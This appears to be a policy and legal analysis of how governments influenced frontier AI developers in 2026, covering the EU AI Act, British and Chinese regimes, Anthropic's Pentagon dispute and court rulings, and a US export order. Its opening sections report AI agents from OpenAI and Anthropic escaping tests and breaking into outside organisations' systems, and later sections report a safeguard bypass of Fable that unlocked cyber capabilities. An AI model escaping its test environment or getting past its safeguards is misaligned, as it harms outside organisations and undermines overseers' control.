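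After their agents broke into other organisations' systems over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which was relaying a Euronews report. That report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

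On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. It had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. At least one other incident did. MLex reported at the start of September that OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website.

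### Does the research exemption cover testing?

The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so the exemption seems to protect the companies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

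One counterargument is that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company is plainly operating in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment. This argument is persuasive about what the law ought to do but weaker as a reading of the text, since the drafters probably had in mind companies that chose to test outside the laboratory.

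Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires companies to address risks from a model's development as well as its release, and the code calls for risk assessments throughout a model's life. If OpenAI tests a model carelessly and later sells it in Europe, the Commission can argue that the test was part of developing a covered product. That argument doesn't work for a model that OpenAI never releases.

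Whether the EU AI Act covers such models depends largely on whether internal use counts. Pistillo (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, examines the possible readings in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". It might therefore cover a developer that gives its European staff an unreleased system to work with. However, this phrase applies to AI systems, meaning finished tools, while the duties on general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. Pistillo concludes that the Act probably covers internal deployment unless the company built and uses the system solely for scientific research. Testing before internal deployment would remain exempt.

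On that reading, the Hugging Face case depends partly on what OpenAI was using the models for when they escaped. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The model's internal-only status helps OpenAI if it was only being tested, but not if staff were already using it for everyday work. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act just because it stays in-house.

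The Commission told MLex that internal use might amount to placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies legal certainty. In his view, lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption did cover these incidents. A broad exemption would also give companies an incentive to keep their most dangerous models for their own use to avoid European duties.

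### Britain: testing by agreement

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act without human control. They also try to get past the models' safeguards. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They got around the built-in safeguards in most attempts, which was typical of models at the time, and Anthropic went ahead with the release.

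A company can refuse access, offer too little time or ignore the findings. In April 2024, five months after leading developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to let governments test their models, Politico reported that most had still not given the institute access before a release. Access later improved, probably partly because a company that wants to find flaws in its safeguards benefits from free testing by the institute's specialists. The arrangement also lets companies share sensitive material without creating evidence for a fine. But a company has the strongest reason to keep the testers out when it expects a bad result, which is when testing matters most.

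The British government promised in July 2024 to seek binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI law in September, but Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come first. The institute is therefore unlikely to gain legal powers soon.

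### China: approval for public services, pledges for catastrophic risks

China controls the release of public AI services more tightly than the EU does. Its Interim Measures took effect in August 2023 and cover generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that a company must register its model with regulators and pass a security assessment before launch. The company must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate and is reasonably reliable. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risk categories and sets numerical thresholds for the tests. The standard is only a recommendation, but it shows companies what regulators look for.

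These rules mostly concern the content a model produces. They do not require companies to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. Official guidance discusses both dangers but isn't binding. So the Chinese state holds most of the five powers over political content, while companies keep most of them over the catastrophic risks that Western safety frameworks cover.

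Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. A new version in July 2025 added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, wrote the most detailed Chinese framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, as an example for developers. Its "yellow lines" call for more safeguards, and its "red lines" can stop a model's development or release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks but has not published the results.

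Zhang and colleagues recommend that China make testing for catastrophic risks compulsory and require frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks. This would fit the country's emergency system, which already puts preparation and early warning before disaster response. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That wording could cover training and internal use, which the Interim Measures leave out.

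There is little public evidence of how far Chinese companies can bargain with the state. The best example is probably the Interim Measures. The April 2023 draft would have made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data. After a public consultation, the final text asked them only to take effective measures to improve that accuracy, and exempted models that companies do not offer to the public in China. Companies and academics had criticised the draft, and their objections may well have contributed to these changes. But the government also wanted a strong domestic industry and might have softened the rules without any lobbying. Once the rules are in force, a Chinese company has few good alternatives to complying, because it can't easily give up its home market or launch without registering.

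### Does the strictest rule spread?

A strict rule in one large market can change what companies do everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect": a company that wants to sell in Europe applies the European rule worldwide because running two versions of its business would cost more. Safety testing could well spread this way. A company trains a model once, so the results of a test it runs for the Commission also apply to the model it will sell in Texas. Security for model weights could spread too, since a thief who steals them in one country can use them in any other. Filters on a model's answers are easier to vary from place to place, so China's content rules are much less likely to spread.

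OpenAI's compliance document of May 2026, which combined Californian and European definitions of risk, is some evidence of this effect. But CSIS found that American state laws and international rules had converged on four elements: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk reduction. Companies were already doing much of this in 2023, before the AI Act became law. CSIS also found that the strictest American proposals had failed, while laws that resembled industry practice had passed. The most widespread rules therefore seem to have come from the companies rather than from Brussels, though Europe added more risks for companies to address and a serious fine.

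### Is leaving a market a credible threat?

Suppose the company with a turnover of €50 billion earns €10 billion of it in the EU. If it left, it would lose that €10 billion every year to avoid a fine of at most €1.5 billion, and its rivals would take its customers. A threat to leave is credible only if obeying the rule would cost more than the market is worth, for example because the company would have to weaken its models everywhere. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, then a draft, but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

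Holding back a single product costs a company much less, and the company can do it for months and reverse it at any time. In July 2024 Meta decided not to release an upcoming model for text and images in the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The threat to withhold a product is strongest when the government itself needs the product. In spring 2026 European officials wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, partly to understand the danger to their own systems. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, meanwhile, gave the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

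The Commission replied to Anthropic that in August it would gain the power to insist on access "if needed". A company can use a regulator's need for its model to gain time, but that advantage shrinks once the regulator can legally demand access. If a company left the EU market, Europeans would still face some dangers, because an agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a website in Germany.

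### When governments' demands conflict

Some conflicts between these rules are easy to resolve. If China requires a chatbot to follow the party line and Europe requires respect for free expression, a company can offer different versions or stay out of one market. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so China's Interim Measures have little effect on them.

Conflicts over access to the same model are harder. On 12 June 2026, while the Commission was still pressing for access to Mythos, the US government barred people who weren't American citizens from using it. While that order applied, Anthropic could hardly have let European officials test the model without Washington's permission. Similarly, a developer might learn from the classified American test of cyber capabilities that its model was dangerous, yet be unable to give the Commission the results. In such cases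 a company will probably obey the government that can harm it more. For an American developer, that is usually the US government, which can cut off contracts, exports and foreign customers at once.

A company can also gain from a dispute between governments. When American officials complained about the code of practice, Meta gained a powerful ally in its refusal to sign. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic, it will have to deal with a response from the American government as well as an appeal in court.

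An international agreement could remove some of these conflicts. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the EU was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections, and Britain hopes to negotiate its compact in 2027. Companies would benefit from one set of tests and one deadline for reporting an incident. However, they could no longer play governments off against each other, unless the agreement was so weak that each country kept applying its own rules.

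## The government as customer: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government has few laws that let it dictate a frontier developer's safety rules, but as a customer it can ask for changes to them in a contract. The developer can accept, propose something else or lose the sale. How far a change spreads depends partly on cost. A company with only one version of a model may have to apply the change to all its customers. Anthropic had a separate line of models for national security work, Claude Gov, and could set looser rules there without changing its commercial products.

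If a government and a supplier can't agree on terms, the government has several possible responses, which differ greatly in what they cost the supplier:

- **Declining to buy.** The agency ends its contract and goes elsewhere. The supplier loses that agency's money.
- **Excluding the supplier from a supply chain.** Other companies that sell to the agency must also keep the supplier's product out of their work for it. This normally requires a statute and a finding that the product is a security risk.
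- **Punishing the supplier beyond that.** For example, the government might tell its contractors to stop all business with the supplier, including business that has nothing to do with the government.

President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" is a mild case of government influence because it mostly concerns what the government buys. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, meaning that the developer has not deliberately built in partisan judgments. Contracts must include these principles, and a vendor that breaks them may have to pay for the removal of its model. A vendor can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. The order doesn't stop a company from selling a different model to other customers, though some companies may prefer to change their main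 model rather than maintain two.

### From the first contracts to the refusal

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) describes a relationship between Anthropic and the US government that had gone well until late 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic to support top secret projects. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

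Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see directly how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. This was a clear case of government influence, since Anthropic would presumably have kept the other restrictions if the Pentagon hadn't objected. The change applied to the terms for one customer and did not alter the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

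Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He had political reasons as well, and in a January 2026 essay he called for a "hard line" against abuses of AI within democracies.

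On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so exempting Anthropic would have meant making an exception to a general rule. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and, according to Anthropic's undisputed account, called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

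Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The designation and its effects

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. This went well beyond ending a contract or keeping Claude out of military systems.

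Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He also complained about the company's statements to the press, and about an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record connected this episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use.

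On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. These estimates come from the company's own evidence in a lawsuit. A court blocked most of the measures within a month, so nobody has seen their full effect.

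### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement hours after the government broke with Anthropic. OpenAI said it would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract language it published allows the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only in cases where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" as well.

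The main difference is that Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses even if they were legal, while OpenAI mostly tied its limits to existing law and policy. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". He had a point about the wording, though OpenAI was a rival that had just replaced his company. A promise to keep humans in control wherever the rules already require it adds fairly little, although OpenAI could cite the contract if the Pentagon broke those rules.

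OpenAI may be better able to enforce its terms, however. It said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and involve security-cleared staff. A safeguard can block a request that Anthropic's policy could only make a breach of contract. This arrangement fits poorly with the Pentagon's stated fear of Anthropic, since a supplier that runs safeguards on a live system has more opportunity to interfere with it than one that hands over a finished model.

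### Judge Lin's ruling under the 2010 law

Hegseth had relied on two statutes that Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. The case before Lin, in San Francisco, concerned section 3252 of the military code. Congress enacted that section after a 2010 Senate report warned of attacks through military computer systems. It lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an adversary might use the supplier's products to sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic also challenged Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors.

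Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that restored the situation as it stood before 27 February. It did not require the Pentagon to buy or use Claude. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

On free speech, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without them. Lin found plenty of evidence of motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in place for about two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

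The government replied that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this, partly because the government had also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk, which makes it hard to believe that the refusal alone caused the designation.

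Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute. Congress was worried about covert sabotage, but Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. Once the Pentagon installs a version of Claude, Anthropic can't access it, change it or switch it off. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before use. By the summer the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and was arguing instead that it might "poison" a later version. Lin answered that many suppliers of military software could do the same.

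The designation also had procedural flaws. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the negotiator, wrote this one. The law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which milder measures it considered, but its letters named none. Anthropic had no chance to correct the factual mistakes before the designation, and Lin held that this violated due process. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, but it defeated a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

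### The D.C. Circuit's ruling under the 2018 law

The second case went straight to a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave that court sole authority to hear challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a page in Clearinghouse's database of court cases.

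On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law covers sabotage and also the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, the majority read "manipulate" as to arrange, operate or control skilfully, and "deny" as to decline to allow. Neither requires bad intentions. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

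On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains a new version to refuse certain tasks. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the majority, such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One known example is fairly weak evidence about military systems, because it involved a health agency using the commercial version of Claude. The judges responded more persuasively to Anthropic's point that it can't alter a model after delivery, saying that the military will need new versions and that Anthropic trains them.

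The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It agreed that the law protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. It also found that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless, because Anthropic later saw the supporting documents, replied to them and lost its request for reconsideration in June.

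Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, Congress did not mean to include a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

Henderson's reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about supply chain attacks. The majority's reading is a possible meaning of the words, but it covers a great many ordinary products. For example, a drone maker that builds in a maximum altitude also controls how its product works and disallows some uses. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the drone was necessary for national security, but courts tend to defer to such findings. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the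 majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower target.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company now gets less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree to a rehearing, but bases this forecast on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

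### How both rulings can stand

Each court ruled on a different order under a different definition. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower 2010 law, but that they did not control its own case. The rulings leave the government's measures in this position:

| Measure | Status after both rulings |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops buying Claude | Allowed |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law | In force |
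| Designation under the 2010 law | Blocked |
| Ban on any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked |
| Order to all federal agencies to stop using Claude | Blocked for most of the agencies Anthropic sued |

The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile than their orders. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, even though the same official made both designations on the same day. Lin was also judging the broader measures and the hostile posts that announced them. That may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because she found retaliation in the designation itself.

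The exclusion matters more to military contractors than Lin's ruling does. They can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it elsewhere. Some will probably find it simpler to drop Claude altogether, an option that lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Civilian agencies can use Claude. Even parts of the defence establishment seem to have wanted Anthropic's technology. News outlets reported in April that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the company's Mythos model.

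### The argument that a supplier may not limit lawful military use

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His position can be set out in four steps:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces act, within the law.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes over part of that decision.
3. Voters can't remove the supplier, and it doesn't see the intelligence behind an operation.
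4. A supplier should therefore sell to the military without limits on lawful use, or not sell to it at all.

A critic can object to the first step that the executive branch often decides for itself what is lawful, at least at first, and that a defence secretary can change Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. If Amodei is right that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, "any lawful use" could permit uses that Congress never considered. Hegseth's supporters can reply that Congress should then change the law, because companies that fill the gaps themselves may apply values the public doesn't share.

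The second step is also doubtful. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits in earlier contracts, so arguably officials made the decision and later changed their minds. The step is more convincing once the military depends on a product. A limit that seemed harmless at signing might matter in a crisis, and replacing a model takes time, as Hegseth's six-month transition suggests. Michael also said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission if it needed an exception during an operation. That arrangement would be much more like a veto than a fixed rule in a contract.

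Even if every step of the argument is right, it justifies only the Pentagon's refusal to buy from Anthropic. To justify excluding Anthropic from contractors' work as well, the Pentagon must also argue that Claude would bring the same restrictions into military systems through other companies' products. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted something close to this. A ban covering agencies with no role in national security needs a different justification, and Lin found no evidence for one.

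### The argument that a supplier may refuse

Anthropic's side can make its case in four steps too:

1. Unless a law compels it, a company may choose what to sell and on what terms.
2. A company shouldn't sell its product for a use that it believes to be unsafe or seriously wrong.
3. The government can buy from someone else, so a refusal doesn't leave the country undefended.
4. The company may therefore refuse, and the government should do no more than take its business elsewhere.

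The first step doesn't rule out the government passing or invoking a law that compels supply. It also proves less than it seems to, because the government is as free to choose its terms as the company is. Arms makers, for instance, don't usually keep a say in lawful military operations.

On the second step, Anthropic's case is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. The company knows a lot about how its models fail, and a mistake by an autonomous weapon can kill people. But the Pentagon does its own testing and knows more about the conditions in which it would use the model. With surveillance, much of Anthropic's worry is that AI would work too well. That is a moral and political judgment, and engineers have no special authority to make it, but a company doesn't need such authority to decline work it thinks is wrong.

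The third step was plausible in February 2026, when OpenAI reached an agreement within hours. It would fail if all the leading developers insisted on the same limits, because their combined refusal could then limit what the military was able to do. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but a joint refusal has become riskier for their employers. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

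## Permission to release a model: the June 2026 export order

After the Pentagon excluded Claude, Anthropic could still sell its models to most other customers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a much stronger power to force the company to withdraw its two most capable models three days after their launch.

A release power is a government's power to decide whether a model can be released, either by licensing it beforehand or by blocking a release that would otherwise go ahead. Under either form, an official can overrule the company. Testing before release is milder, because the company can ignore the findings. Liability also leaves the decision to the company, which pays afterwards if its model causes harm. Liability works badly for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. A release power could prevent such a catastrophe, but an official who is too cautious keeps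 a useful product from people, and that loss is hard to measure.

### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected.

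Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on Thursday 11 June that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. According to the company's side, officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The models stayed online. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence. This one required a licence before Anthropic gave any "foreign person", anywhere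 in the world, access to either model. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately and also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A company that already verified its users' identities could have kept serving Americans.

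Two weeks of negotiations followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to a list of more than 100 approved organisations, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. He kept the restrictions on Fable. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

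### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, said a trusted partner had bypassed the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said officials then asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order when Amodei refused. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. According to an unconfirmed report, the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

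Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow bypass that had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of them, which every model Anthropic tested could also do. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

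Anthropic's tests are the best public evidence, and they support its claim that the reported answers gave attackers little new help. They don't rule out that the same method could have drawn more harmful answers from Fable, which is much more capable than the models in the comparison. The government has not published an assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said CAISI, the department's testing office, was responsible for assessing models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable had before the order and those it had after, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, their findings gave the order little support, although strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

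The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei refused to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused. Anthropic did resist withdrawing the model, arguing that the bypass was narrow.

The order changed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company might have fixed the bypass anyway, but it would probably not have accepted that side effect so quickly for a problem it considered minor.

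### Is using a model over the internet an export?

The US government had applied export controls to software before, most famously to encryption in the 1990s, but never to the use of an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
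- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it inform a company that certain exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that they will serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

The department had mostly used "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These letters avoid the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Kessler said they also don't need the sign-off from other departments that a licence application does.

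When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a "deemed export." US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. If a French engineer on a temporary visa opens a company's controlled design files in San Francisco, for example, the law treats the company as having exported them to France.

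The theory fits model weights best. If the engineer works at Anthropic and can copy Fable's weights, the company has released the technology itself. But a customer in Paris who asks Fable to correct a program receives only an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives two reasons to doubt that such use is a "release". The export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The rule on deemed exports also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

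Mayer Brown adds that the bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that export controls don't cover remote use of cloud software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power, though legislatures sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

The government has two plausible replies. One relies on distillation, in which a developer asks another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A foreign laboratory could gradually extract some of a model's abilities this way, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do it. But this kind of argument seems to fail under the object code rule, since people can also extract source code from object code with enough work.

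The other reply is that the model's answers are the technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes help with cyberattack tools. This is a stronger argument because the user plainly receives the answer. But it covers only dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter covered all foreign use, including harmless requests such as those for recipes. To justify that scope, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers, which is the factual question the two sides disputed.

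The order's breadth is another weakness. The provision on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Britons. The department could argue that hostile users can hide behind accounts in friendly countries, but Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion argued no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm. No court has therefore ruled on the department's theory, and the department could use it again. Its authority looks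 fairly strong over model weights and weak over ordinary use, but the order achieved its purpose before any judge could consider it.

### What Anthropic agreed to

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government. It also made a promise about serious bypasses and proposed a shared scale for judging them.

| What Anthropic agreed to do | Which of the five powers it affects |
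|---|---|
| Give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | Judging compliance, which it now shares |
| Quickly report significant bypasses and misuse, and let officials test the fixes | Judging compliance |
| Provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing | None directly, but officials become better able to judge |
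| Work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and testing standard | Writing the rule |
| Draft a shared scale for the severity of bypasses | Interpreting the rule |
| Begin countermeasures immediately after confirming a bypass of the most severe kind | Writing the rule, since Anthropic set itself a new duty |

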